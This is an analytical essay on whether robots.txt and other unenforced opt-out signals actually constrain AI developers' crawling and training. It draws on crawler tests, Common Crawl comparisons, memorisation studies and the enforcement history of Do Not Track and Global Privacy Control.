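# Do Unenforced Opt-Outs Constrain AI Developers?

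## How opt-out signals work and who receives them

An opt-out signal is a notice from a content holder or project maintainer that tells AI developers or their systems not to do something, such as copy a website, train on a painting, or send machine-written code to an open-source project. Most of these signals carry no penalty, so it takes evidence to determine whether they constrain anyone. That requires knowing whether developers obeyed, and whether those who did would have done the same without being asked. It also requires knowing whether material whose owner refused reached the models anyway, through a copy on another site or a dataset compiled years earlier.

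Researchers have mostly measured opt-outs on the web, where the oldest and most common signal is robots.txt, a public text file at the root of a website in which the owner asks crawlers to stay away from some or all pages. Crawlers are programs that load a page, collect its links, and repeat the process on the linked pages. Search engines use them to build indexes, and AI developers use them to gather training text. A compliant crawler fetches robots.txt before anything else on a site, but nothing in the technology forces it to, and an ordinary web server will send the same pages to a crawler that skips the file.

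### Reading a robots.txt file

Martijn Koster, a Dutch software engineer, proposed the format in 1994. It became a formal standard only in 2022, when the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind many of the internet's technical rules, published it as RFC 9309. Here is a short file for an imaginary magazine that wants to appear in AI search but does not want to train models:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
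User-agent: ClaudeBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/free/

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

A User-agent line identifies a crawler by the name its operator chose. One or more of these lines and the rules beneath them form a group. The first group covers GPTBot and ClaudeBot, the crawlers that OpenAI and Anthropic use to collect training data. A rule matches every address whose path begins with the characters in the rule. Every path begins with a slash, so "Disallow: /" covers the magazine's whole site.

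The second group covers a crawler that OpenAI uses for search. The address /archive/free/essay.html matches both the Disallow rule, /archive/, and the Allow rule, /archive/free/. According to Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *RFC 9309*, the longest match applies, wherever it appears in the group. The Allow rule has 14 characters and the Disallow rule has 9, so the crawler may load the essay. The address /archive/1998.html matches only the Disallow rule, so the crawler may not load it. If an Allow and a Disallow rule are equivalent, the Allow rule should apply. The crawler may also load any address that matches no rule, such as /about.html.

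The asterisk in the last group stands for every crawler that the file does not name elsewhere, though people easily misread it as covering all crawlers. A named crawler follows its own group and ignores the asterisk group, so OAI-SearchBot may load /drafts/ in this example, though the magazine surely meant to keep it out. The magazine would have to repeat the /drafts/ rule in OAI-SearchBot's group.

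A new training crawler is not named in the file, so it may take everything except /drafts/. An owner who wants to opt out of AI training by naming each crawler has to know all their names and keep up with new ones. Disallowing the whole site under the asterisk would cover new crawlers, but it would also disallow every search engine that the file does not name. Permission has been the default from the start. Under The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), all robots are welcome on a site with an empty robots.txt.

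A missing robots.txt file also counts as permission. If the server answers the request for the file with an error code in the 400s, the crawler may load any page. These codes include 404 ("not found"), but also 401 and 403, which a server uses to refuse a visitor. If the code is in the 500s, which signals a fault on the server, the crawler must treat the entire site as off limits. After a long outage (the standard gives 30 days as an example), it may proceed as if the file did not exist.

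Under the 400s rule in RFC 9309, a site whose firewall refuses a crawler's request for robots.txt has placed no restrictions on that crawler. Anthropic warns site owners that blocking its crawlers' network addresses "impedes our ability to read your robots.txt file" and so may not work as a lasting opt-out. Researchers can also misread these refusals. AnswerIndex's *Six days on, blocking barely moved and llms.txt is flat* (2026), a survey of 10,000 of the most popular websites, at first counted 715 sites that had refused to serve their robots.txt as blocking every AI crawler. This error accounted for about 40% of the apparent opt-outs from GPTBot, and correcting it lowered the share of sites disallowing GPTBot from 25.2% to 16.8%.

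Koster and his co-authors write that robots.txt rules "are not a form of access authorization", and that an owner who needs to protect a page should use a password or something similar. Listing a path in robots.txt also reveals its location, since anyone can read the file.

### Training crawlers, search crawlers, fetchers and the undeclared

A robots.txt rule addresses a program by name, and the larger AI companies now run several programs under different names for different jobs.

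GPTBot is a training crawler, which collects pages that OpenAI may use to train its models. OAI-SearchBot is a search crawler, which visits pages so that ChatGPT's search feature can find and cite them later. OpenAI treats the two settings as independent, as the magazine's file does. It leaves sites that refuse the search crawler out of ChatGPT's search answers, though a bare link may still appear. ChatGPT-User is a user-triggered fetcher, which loads a page when a person asks ChatGPT something that calls for it.

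Whether robots.txt governs a fetcher at all is a point on which the companies differ. OpenAI's position is that the rules "may not apply", because a user initiated the request. Google gives the same reason for its own user-triggered fetchers, which it says generally ignore robots.txt, and since March 2026 the list has included Google-Agent, a program that browses the web and carries out tasks for users. Anthropic, by contrast, says that its fetcher, Claude-User, respects the file. An owner who writes identical rules for the three companies has therefore sent a request that two of them do not regard as binding on their fetchers even in principle. (What the programs do in practice is a separate matter from what their operators announce.)

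An undeclared crawler collects pages without naming its operator, often posing as an ordinary browser. The asterisk group in robots.txt covers it, as it covers any program the file doesn't name, but the site owner cannot tell from the server's records who runs the crawler and so has nobody to complain to.

The categories also overlap. Googlebot gathers pages for Google's search engine and its AI products in one pass. SEOmator, a vendor of search-optimisation tools, analysed traffic data from Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of roughly a fifth of all websites. Its *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026) puts 39.2% of AI-related crawler requests in this mixed class, 43.8% in training, 11.6% in search and 3.9% in user-triggered requests. A site owner cannot block a mixed crawler by name for only one of its purposes. Google instead lets owners disallow "Google-Extended", a name that no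 separate crawler uses, to ask it not to train its Gemini models on pages that Googlebot will fetch regardless. The owner's server records look the same whether or not Google honours the request, because compliance happens inside Google after the pages are copied. Researchers who study server logs can therefore catch a crawler loading a page it was asked to leave alone, but they cannot see what a company does with a page it was allowed to load.

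### The other signals

Lines in robots.txt make up the great bulk of the signals on the open web. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites and found that such lines were the main mechanism for more than 93% of the opt-outs in each country. The rest of the field looks like this:

- Noai tags are markers in the code of a page, by which artists, other site owners or the platforms that host them ask whoever collects the page not to use it for AI. A crawler meets the tag only after it has loaded the page, so the request concerns use and comes too late to stop the fetching.
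- TDMRep, short for TDM Reservation Protocol, is a way for rightholders to declare in a file, a page header or a tag that they reserve the right to text and data mining. It addresses anyone who mines the content, and it fits EU copyright law, which permits mining of lawfully accessible works unless the rightholder has reserved that use in machine-readable form.
- Content Signals, which Cloudflare introduced in 2025, are lines inside robots.txt such as "Content-Signal: ai-train=no". Site owners, or the platforms that write their files, use them to name a purpose instead of a crawler, and so address every operator at once. (A shared training signal that several AI companies backed in October 2026 also works by purpose.)
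- No-AI licences are conditions that authors, programmers and publishers attach to a work: others may copy it, but not to train AI. They bind, or try to bind, anyone who takes a copy, including people who never visited the author's own site.
- Removal requests go from an artist, author or programmer to a particular company or keeper of a dataset, and ask it to delete works it already holds.
- Contribution bans are rules by which the maintainers of an open-source project, the people who decide which changes to accept, refuse AI-generated code or text. Here the unwanted traffic runs towards the project. The people whom a ban addresses first are contributors who use AI tools, and the developer of the tool comes into it mainly through how the tool behaves when it meets the ban.

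The sender of an opt-out signal is often not the author of the work. Lawenda points out that content management systems, shop platforms and hosting companies write robots.txt files for thousands of sites at a time. Site owners also frequently do not hold the rights to what is on their sites. A novelist whose chapter appears on a magazine's website has no say over the magazine's robots.txt file.

An opt-out can also miss a crawler that supplies text to AI developers. Common Crawl archives large parts of the web, and its archive is the main source of web data for training AI models. Its crawler, CCBot, reads a site's robots.txt when it visits, but developers can later download the archive without visiting the site. Among the sites in Lawenda's survey that opted out by naming AI crawlers, the share that also blocked CCBot ranged from only 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland. The remaining sites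 had blocked one or more AI companies, but those companies could still get the same text from the archive.

### The bargain with search engines, and what training did to it

Koster's standard began as a remedy for overloaded servers. In 1993 and 1994, some robots bombarded sites with rapid requests or downloaded the same files repeatedly. Others wandered into endless trees of automatically generated pages or triggered scripts with side effects, such as casting votes. The 1994 text describes the standard as a consensus among most robot authors, "not enforced by anybody". Even so, Koster (1994) reported in *ANNOUNCE* that July that most robots then in operation either used it or had promised to support it soon.

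Obeying the rules took very little effort. A robot had to download one small file per site, and the rules in that file often helped the robot's operator. One sample rule in the 1994 document keeps robots out of an infinite space of generated addresses, where a search engine would have wasted bandwidth collecting junk. Much of what site owners disallowed was material that no search engine wanted.

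Belson and Rhea, writing for Cloudflare in mid-2025, recall in *The crawl before the fall… of referrals* that publishers welcomed search crawlers because they brought readers, who still had to click through to see anything beyond a short title. By their account, the older search crawlers read a site a couple of times, or less, for each visitor they sent. Pierce (2024), in *The text file that runs the internet*, calls the arrangement a "handshake deal", and it lasted for nearly three decades with no formal penalty for breaking it. Google still says that its common crawlers, including Googlebot, always respect robots.txt when they crawl automatically. This history is weak evidence of how well robots.txt works against an operator who badly wants the pages it covers, because the search era seldom tested that.

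AI training changed what site owners want to withhold. A training crawler sends no visitors back to the site, because it collects text for a model that can later answer in its own words. Owners now want to withhold the articles and stories themselves, which are what the developer came for. The timing of an objection also matters more, because a search engine can drop a page from its index when the owner objects, whereas a model that has finished training keeps whatever it learned. Anthropic accordingly describes a restriction on ClaudeBot as a signal about a site's "future materials".

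Cloudflare has tried to measure the exchange between AI companies and websites by dividing the pages a company's crawlers request by the visitors its products send. For one week in June 2025, Belson and Rhea reported 70,900 pages per visitor for Anthropic. The true ratio was lower by an unknown amount, because visits count only if the browser reports where the click came from, and Claude's app does not report this. Cloudflare has also given different ratios for Google. PPC Land's *crawl to referral ratio*, an explainer from a marketing trade site, notes that Cloudflare's chief executive spoke of 15 pages per visitor in May 2025, while the company's July data gave 5.4.

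SEOmator's reading of the same Cloudflare series shows how far the ratios moved in 2026:

| Company | Pages crawled per visitor sent, January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 47,778 | 484 |
| OpenAI | 1,308 | 782 |
| Perplexity | 111 | 4,049 |
| Google | 3.7 | 3.8 |

OpenAI's October figure is inflated because links in ChatGPT largely stopped showing sites where visitors came from that month; the September figure was 340. SEOmator attributes Anthropic's hundredfold fall to Claude's products starting to send readers to the sources they cite. Those visits come from search and live answers, but the ratio combines all of a company's programs. Training's share of AI crawling was about 44% in both January and October, and a page collected for training still brings its owner no visitors. Sites that admit search crawlers and fetchers have therefore regained part of the old exchange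 of content for visitors, but only from those programs.

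## The difference between complying with a signal and being constrained by it

Many site owners refuse training crawlers, and some of those crawlers stay away. A server log can show that a crawler did not visit, but not whether its operator changed plans because of the refusal or never wanted the pages.

Compliance is behaviour that matches the request in a signal, whatever the reason. Constraint is a change in behaviour that would not have happened without the signal. An effect on the model is a difference in its training data or capabilities that results from such a change.

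A developer can comply with a signal without being constrained by it. If a developer collects only English text and a thousand Hungarian sites disallow its crawler, the crawler will comply, but it would have skipped those sites anyway. A signal can also constrain a developer without affecting its model, as when the developer drops a plan to crawl a newspaper's site because of an opt-out and downloads the same articles from an archive. A signal can even change the behaviour of a crawler that doesn't comply. A crawler that used to load a site every day and now loads it once a month because the owner refused is still breaking the rule, so violations in a log do not prove that the signal had no influence.

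Researchers need different evidence to show compliance, constraint and an effect on the model. They can check compliance in server logs. To measure constraint, they have to know what the crawler would have done without the rule, and the cleanest way to find out is to add the rule to some randomly chosen sites and not to others. To find an effect on the model, they have to search the training data, which developers seldom publish, or test the model for text that appeared only on the refusing site.

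### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a developer could train on 100,000 pages from 1,000 websites with 100 pages each. Eighty of the sites (8%) disallow the developer's crawler, and it obeys them all, so compliance is perfect. The developer would have taken all 8,000 of those pages if nobody had objected, so constraint is complete too. But the developer downloads two thirds of them, about 5,333, from public archives, so the training corpus shrinks by 2,667 pages, or 2.7%.

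As a formula:

share of corpus lost = s × w × (1 − a)

Here s is the share of pages whose owners refuse, w is the share of those pages that the developer wanted but did not crawl because of the refusal, and a is the share of these uncrawled pages that it gets by another route. In the example, the loss is 0.08 × 1 × 1/3, or about 2.7%. If the developer had wanted only half of the refused pages, the loss would be 1.3%, but the server logs would be the same.

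The 8% is high for the open web as a whole. Lawenda found opt-out rates from 0.70% of sites in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic, which would put the loss at 0.2% to 1.3% if everything else in the example stayed the same. But the example treats all sites as equal. Large, professionally run sites opt out more often and probably hold more of the text that developers want, so the true loss could be much larger than a count of sites implies.

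An opt-out that removes little from the corpus can still succeed completely for a particular owner. In the example, the 2,667 pages with no copy elsewhere stayed out of the model because their owners refused.

### Two arguments about unenforced signals

One can argue that unenforced signals constrain developers. On this argument, crawlers act differently on sites that refuse them, and no law or technical barrier forces them to, so the signal causes the difference.

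The evidence that crawlers treat sites differently when they opt out comes mostly from server logs, which identify crawlers by the names they give themselves. A company could keep its named crawler away from a site and collect the same pages with an undeclared one. The logs would then show a difference between sites that opted out and other sites, even though the company had collected pages from both.

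The law also forces some developers to comply. Lawenda notes that the EU's AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect reservations of rights. A developer that sells in Europe may find it simplest to run one crawler with the same policy everywhere, in which case an American blogger who opts out in robots.txt benefits from the European rule. Some site owners who opt out in robots.txt also block the crawler at their server, which prevents it from accessing the site whatever the developer's policy.

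Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the developer wanted the pages. Much of what site owners disallowed in the search era was material that no search company wanted.

The opposing argument is that these signals are cheap talk, the game theory term for messages that are free to send and bind nobody. On this view, developers obey a refusal when they lose little by obeying and reinterpret it as not applying to them when they would lose a lot, so refusals never change anything developers care about.

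There is some evidence that developers are less likely to obey an opt-out when obeying means giving up more. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from Sony AI, cites measurements in which bots followed robots.txt less as its rules became stricter. But it also cites evidence that many bots rarely check the file, and a bot that doesn't check the file isn't responding to how strict its rules are. The deeper problem is that outsiders can't see what a page is worth to a developer. If they assume that a developer gave up little because it obeyed, the claim that obedience depends on how much developers give up becomes impossible to refute.

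The obvious example of reinterpretation is OpenAI and Google's position that robots.txt need not bind user-triggered fetchers. That reading suits both companies, but it has some merit, since Koster wrote the standard for robots that follow links on their own and ordinary browsers have never checked the file. Anthropic competes for the same users and takes the opposite view, so commercial interest does not fully determine how a company reads the rule.

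The cheap-talk argument's conclusion is too strong. In game theory, a message that binds nobody can still change what the recipient does if the two sides want similar things, though it loses influence as their interests diverge. AI training has made the interests of site owners and crawler operators diverge, but perhaps not for every page. A developer that skips many low-value pages because of opt-outs has still changed what it collects.

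The two sides disagree about how developers' compliance changes as pages become more valuable to them and harder to get elsewhere. If developers leave alone even valuable pages that they cannot get anywhere else, the cheap-talk argument is wrong. If they comply only when the pages are easy to replace, signals constrain them only over material that hardly affects the model.

### Why a developer might obey without a penalty

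At least five mechanisms could lead a company to obey someone who cannot punish it, and several could operate in the same company at once.

One reason a company might obey an unenforced opt-out is to protect its reputation. A journalist or security firm might catch its crawler breaking the rules, and the story could put off customers or recruits. If this is why a company obeys, we would expect its named crawlers to behave better than programs that outsiders cannot trace to it. We would also expect it to be more careful with famous publishers than with unknown ones, and to improve its conduct after an exposure.

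A company may also comply out of reciprocity, because it wants something else from the site, such as access for its search crawler or a licensing deal. If so, compliance should be higher for sites with something to offer, and lower for a site that has already blocked all of the company's bots and has nothing left to withdraw.

A company may also obey opt-outs because doing so removes only a small share of its corpus. In that case, obedience should decline as good text becomes scarce, whether or not anyone is watching.

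Staff norms work differently because nobody has to weigh whether to comply. Engineers who regard ignoring robots.txt as bad practice will build a crawler that obeys it on obscure and famous sites alike, even where no one could detect a violation. Signs of such norms would include staff objecting when a manager proposes to ignore the file, and the crawler's behavior changing when a new team takes over.

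Finally, a company may fear a future law or lawsuit. If so, its conduct should change around court rulings and new statutes, and it should be more careful to respect a refusal in a form a court would recognise than a request in ordinary language.

Some of these predictions overlap. Concern for reputation and fear of a lawsuit both give a company reason to be careful with large publishers, which can attract press coverage and afford lawyers. An obscure European site with a legally valid reservation of rights would help separate the two motives, since ignoring it carries some legal risk and almost no risk of bad publicity. A famous illustrator's public plea with no legal standing is the opposite case. To tell whether a company obeys because it loses little by doing so or because its engineers object to ignoring opt-outs, researchers would need to look at pages that are valuable, scarce and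 unwatched. The company would take those pages in the first case but not in the second.

It matters why developers comply with opt-outs, because different reasons would stop applying under different conditions. Developers who comply because they give up little by doing so could stop when they run short of good text, and those who comply for fear of lawsuits could stop after a court rules in their favour.

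### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Nobody can rerun the history of robots.txt with a law behind it, but something close to that experiment has happened with two browser settings. Do Not Track (DNT) and Global Privacy Control (GPC) each add a short line to the requests that a browser sends, asking websites and their advertisers to limit what they do with the user's data. Neither has anything to do with AI. Zimmeck, Pandit and colleagues (2025), in *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?*, compare them in detail, though Zimmeck co-edits the GPC specification and so has a stake in its success. The main differences are these:

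| | Do Not Track | Global Privacy Control |
|---|---|---|
| What the browser sends | One of two values: the user permits tracking or refuses it | A single value, sent only when the user refuses the sale or sharing of personal data |
| Who defines the key terms | Each company decides what "tracking" means | State law defines "sale" and "sharing" |
| Browsers | Every major one, though vendors have been removing it | Firefox as a setting, Brave and DuckDuckGo by default |
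| Websites' legal duty | California: disclose how they respond (law passed in 2013) | Honour the signal: California since January 2021, Colorado since July 2024, Connecticut since January 2025, New Jersey since July 2025, Oregon since January 2026 |

DNT dates from 2009. Every major browser adopted it, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, so a lack of browser support does not explain its failure. In 2011, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, formed a working group to define how the signal should work. The group's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019) sets out practices to which a server "may claim adherence", so companies were free not to make that claim.

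In 2012 Microsoft decided to turn DNT on by default in Internet Explorer. The advertising industry objected that the signal now expressed Microsoft's choice rather than the user's. In September 2013 the Digital Advertising Alliance, the industry's self-regulatory body, left the working group, according to the National Law Review. W3C closed the group in January 2019, citing insufficient deployment in the final version of the specification, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*. Zimmeck and colleagues conclude that the signal had a negligible effect overall. They know of only one court that has enforced it, a German court that ruled against LinkedIn only because the company had claimed in its privacy policy to respect DNT. AI companies that publicly promise to follow robots.txt have made a similar statement, but one German ruling is weak support for a general rule.

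This history fits the cheap-talk argument well. Honouring DNT would have deprived advertisers of data they used to target ads, and when a browser default threatened to make the signal common, they disputed what it meant. AI developers could make the same objection to many robots.txt files, since Lawenda found that platform and hosting defaults set between 15% and 78% of the opt-outs in the five countries surveyed. But I am wary of predicting AI developers' conduct from DNT alone. The advertising industry included many firms that the public had never heard of, and concern for reputation may constrain a few famous AI companies more.

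California required businesses to comply with GPC almost from the start, but the requirement seems to have done little at first. In February 2021, a month after it began, fewer than ten websites had adopted the signal. The first settlement over GPC came in August 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million. The California Attorney General alleged that Sephora had sold customers' data without telling them and had failed to process GPC requests, which a business must treat like a click on its "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" link. The state sent notices to other businesses the same day. Until 1 January 2023, a business could avoid liability by fixing the problem within 30 days of a notice. By November 2023, 1,350 of the websites studied in *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) mentioned GPC or similar signals in their privacy policies.

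The penalties have since grown. Healthline, a publisher of health information, paid $1.55 million in July 2025 over opt-out failures, according to Duball's *California's attorney general issues largest CCPA fine to date*. Disney agreed in February 2026 to pay $2.75 million for continuing to sell or share some customers' data after they had opted out, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney Hit With Record Fine in California Privacy Settlement* (2026). In November 2026 the state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, fined the delivery company FedEx $2.975 million, partly for failing to honour opt-out signals, according to its *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026). CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026), published a week later, also announced an order against the clothing retailer Filson. Filson must stop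 all sales and sharing of Californians' data with advertising technology companies through their devices until it can certify that it complies. That order may hurt a small retailer more than the $217,987 Filson was fined.

Even so, fewer than half of the websites researchers have checked register the signal correctly. Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, crawled 11,708 sites and examined their privacy strings, the codes that record whether a visitor has opted out. Among sites that used these codes and showed signs of selling or sharing data, 44% recorded the opt-out in all their codes in December 2023, 43% in February 2024 and 45% in April 2024. Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, crawled 7,896 popular sites from California in late 2025. About 47% of the sites that used the advertising industry's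 codes set them to opt-out when the crawler sent GPC. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes compliance as improving steadily but slowly, which seems about right for a duty nearly six years old.

Researchers can also measure directly whether GPC constrains a site by visiting it with the signal off and then on. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* identifies a small group of sites whose code always recorded an opt-out, whether or not the browser sent GPC, since these sites claim never to sell data. These sites comply with GPC without being constrained by it.

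Aziz and Wilson counted tracking pixels, the invisible images through which advertisers record visits. After an opt-out by GPC or another method, 57% to 64% of sites loaded fewer pixels, but only 5% to 7% stopped loading them entirely. Some of the reductions may be ordinary variation between visits, because the researchers made only one crawl without an opt-out. The remaining pixels do not prove that a site broke the law, because California lets a site keep sending data to a company that acts only as its service provider.

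The comparison with DNT does not isolate the effect of penalties, because California's law supplied definitions as well as fines. Clear definitions alone were evidently not enough, since the state was still finding retailers that ignored GPC in 2022, more than a year after the duty began. The cost of honouring the signal is also about to rise. From January 2027, the California Opt Me Out Act will require browsers to offer an opt-out setting that is easy for "a reasonable person" to find (Orrick, *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation*, 2025). In the survey behind *Usability and Enforceability of Global Privacy Control*, 94% of participants said they would turn GPC on. If websites still comply when far more visitors send the signal, that will be better evidence of constraint than anything measured so far.

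Legal force has also done little to make websites pass a refusal on to other companies. When Aziz and Wilson crawled websites without opting out, 82.7% of advertisers never received any of the industry's standard privacy strings. In another crawl, they inserted correct opt-out strings into the pages, and half of the 20 largest advertisers still received one in fewer than 10% of requests. A robots.txt refusal has the same weakness when a developer downloads the page from an archive. California's regulator, CalPrivacy, has started to address the problem for privacy opt-outs. After the Hertz decision, a CalPrivacy official said that companies must make sure opt-outs are passed along, and on 4 December 2026 CalPrivacy (2026) proposed rules that would require businesses to honour a signal before they deploy tracking technologies used to sell or share data.

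## Whether crawlers that collect training data obey robots.txt

Most of the large companies that run training crawlers publicly promise to obey robots.txt. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) checked the documentation for two dozen AI-related crawler names. It found promises for OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's CCBot, among others, but none for two other training crawlers, ByteDance's Bytespider and Meta's Meta-ExternalAgent. *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance* (Cui, Zha and colleagues) has a similar list that includes more Asian companies. It lists Baidu and Naver as promising to obey, and ByteDance and Huawei as having published no commitment either way.

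### Two test sites that refused every AI crawler

Liu and colleagues then tested the crawlers on two small websites of their own. The robots.txt file on one closed the whole site to all crawlers with an asterisk rule, and the file on the other listed each AI crawler by name. Both sites held basic text and images. The researchers linked to them from other pages under their control, such as personal websites, and logged every request for six months, from September 2024 to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers came without an invitation:

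| Crawler | Operator | Published promise to obey | Conduct on the test sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | Obeyed |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | Obeyed |
| CCBot | Common Crawl | Yes | Obeyed |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | Meta | None found | Obeyed |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | None found | Fetched robots.txt and ignored it |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | Obeyed |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | Obeyed |
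| OAI-SearchBot | OpenAI | Yes | Obeyed |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Yes, at the time | One visit, without fetching robots.txt |

The first five rows list the crawlers that collect training data, and four of these crawlers obeyed robots.txt. The fifth, ByteDance's Bytespider, requested the file before it visited the closed pages, so ByteDance cannot claim it was unaware of the file. Twelve other crawlers on the researchers' list, including Meta's FacebookBot and PerplexityBot, never visited the test site, so the test gives no result for them. This kind of test cannot check Google's promise about Google-Extended, because no crawler visits under that name.

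The logs also provide some evidence that robots.txt constrained the seven obedient crawlers. Both sites disallowed every page, and these crawlers requested robots.txt and left. It is hard to think of another reason for them to stop there. But neither site was open, so the researchers had no record of how much the same crawlers take when nobody objects. The crawlers also gave up little by obeying, because a few pages of basic text are worth next to nothing to a company training a language model.

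Concern for reputation is a poor explanation for this obedience, because no journalist was watching two unknown websites. Staff norms would explain it, but so would how little developers lose by skipping such pages.

User-triggered fetchers behaved less consistently. In November 2024, Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Meta's assistant to load the closed pages, and both requested robots.txt and stopped. The researchers also tested 23 fetchers that other companies run for apps in ChatGPT's store. One obeyed robots.txt, and 20 never requested it. On 28 March 2025, Cui and colleagues asked ChatGPT to summarise a page on their own server, in a directory they had closed to ChatGPT-User. The server logged two requests in the same second, one for robots.txt and one for the forbidden page. At the time, OpenAI still promised in its documentation that ChatGPT-User would honour the file. The company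 now says the rules "may not apply", and *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) lists OpenAI and xAI as companies whose fetchers do not honour robots.txt. OpenAI's position covers only fetchers, so it does not exempt GPTBot.

### Why compliance scores fall as rules get stricter

Two test sites are a small sample, but *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a much larger experiment as evidence that some scrapers obey only selected rules. Researchers tracked 130 self-identified bots on 36 websites over 40 days while replacing the robots.txt file with successively stricter versions. Compliance fell as the rules tightened. Bots that collect data for search-engine optimisation complied most, search engine crawlers were among the least compliant, and AI assistants and AI training scrapers fell in between.

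As with the measurements that Hutiri and colleagues cite, bots that never read the file could account for part of the decline. Imagine one that loads a random page every hour, on a site that tries three rules in turn:

1. Wait 30 seconds between requests.
2. Stay out of a section that holds a quarter of the pages.
3. Stay out of the whole site.

The bot behaves the same way throughout, but its compliance score is 100% under the first rule, about 75% under the second and 0% under the third.

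The same arithmetic explains how AI search crawlers in the experiment could rarely fetch robots.txt and still score well on compliance. A bot's requests can fit a rule by chance or because the bot requests little from the site. A change in the same bot's requests when the file changes is a better sign that the file constrains it.

### What Common Crawl leaves out and what it lets in

Common Crawl publishes what it collects, so outsiders can check its crawler, CCBot, on a far larger scale than any test site allows. Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry's public list of every .sk domain and compared them with the Slovak domains that Common Crawl had recorded between July and September 2026. About a third of the opt-outs were missing from the Common Crawl list, which Lawenda attributes to the absence of sites that block CCBot. If CCBot ignored those blocks, there would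 be no reason for such a gap.

This is stronger evidence of constraint than the two test sites provide. Common Crawl aims to archive as much of the web as it reasonably can, so it presumably would have collected these ordinary websites without the opt-outs. Some of the owners may also have blocked CCBot at their servers, in which case robots.txt would not explain the whole effect.

CCBot can obey every robots.txt file and still collect text that site owners wanted to withhold from AI developers. Cui and colleagues found 1,583 sites that blocked GPTBot completely but gave CCBot full access. The academic publisher Elsevier, for example, blocked GPTBot and Google-Extended but let CCBot crawl everything. The researchers also identified 108 sites whose terms or policies forbid AI training, and found 197,151 pages from 75 of them in FineWeb, a widely used training dataset built from CCBot's crawls.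 They compared robots.txt with the written policies for 98 sites with such bans, and found that 18 allowed full access to all 13 crawlers that feed, or may feed, AI training.

Site owners also make mistakes in robots.txt. Cui and colleagues found 74 files with the line "Disallow: *" where the owner should have written "Disallow: /". One was on weather.com, whose owner meant to block GPTBot. Python's standard robots.txt parser treats that line as allowing access to everything, so an operator whose crawler relies on the parser would collect the whole site in good faith.

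### Refused text inside the models

Cui and colleagues also looked for signs that models had been trained on text from sites that refused AI crawlers. They chose 91 English-language sites whose robots.txt refused five AI crawler names, including GPTBot, Google-Extended and anthropic-ai, an older name that site owners associate with Anthropic. They picked out key sentences from articles on these sites and kept the 2,622 that a Google search found on no more than one page. They gave a model one sentence and asked it for the next one in the article. A model that can supply the next sentence almost word for word has probably seen the article in training.

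For the four commercial models, the researchers made the task easier. Their prompt listed words that the answer had to contain, which they took from the true next sentence. If an attempt failed, they added its wrong words to a list of forbidden ones and tried again. They counted a hit when the answer scored at least 0.83 on ROUGE-L, a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how much of one sentence's wording reappears in the same order in another. They ran 1,796 of the sentences through each model:

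| Model | Hits | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro (Google) | 112 | 6.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 95 | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 65 | 3.6% |
| Command R (Cohere) | 33 | 1.8% |

The hits add up to 305, although the paper's text gives 382.

These hits are hard to interpret because the researchers gave the model the words of the answer. A capable model might put twenty given words into their natural order without having seen the sentence. The researchers found no false hits when they checked OPT, an open model whose training data is public, but that check used their procedure for open models, which works differently. In their most striking example, Claude 3 Haiku reproduced a sentence about college football from pennlive.com almost exactly, including a stray formatting code for bold type, though the list of required words could have included that code.

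Even if every hit is genuine, none shows that a crawler broke a rule, because developers could have collected the pages long before anybody objected. All 1,796 sentences date from before 10 May 2023. OpenAI announced GPTBot on 7 August 2023 and Google introduced Google-Extended that September, so publishers could not refuse either one by name when the articles appeared. GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, had 12 hits on sentences published before 14 February 2019, more than four years before GPTBot existed. Cui and colleagues also acknowledge that developers may have got the text through licensing deals or from companies that resell web data.

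A memorisation test could still show that a crawler disobeyed robots.txt if the sentences first appeared after the refusal and on sites that also refused CCBot. Otherwise, it measures whether refused text reached a model by any route, which matters to the owner but is little evidence of whether the crawler obeyed.

### The claim that crawlers almost never request robots.txt

In November 2026 ScalePost, which sells publishers tools for dealing with AI crawlers, reported that 0.15% of requests from four AI companies, or about one in 667, were for robots.txt. People have taken this to mean that the crawlers rarely check the rules.

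A crawler needs the file only occasionally for each site, though. RFC 9309 lets crawlers keep a copy and advises them not to use one that is more than 24 hours old. OpenAI tells site owners that a change to robots.txt takes about 24 hours to take effect, according to Hartzer's *Technical requirements for AI crawlers*. If a crawler loads p pages from a site between one check and the next, then

share of requests that are for robots.txt = 1 / (p + 1)

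A crawler that checks robots.txt once a day and loads 666 pages a day from a site fully complies with the standard, but only 0.15% of its requests are for robots.txt. If it loads 20 pages a day, that share should be about 4.8%. A share of 0.15% would therefore be suspicious on a small site but unremarkable on a large news site. A total over many sites mostly reflects the busiest ones.

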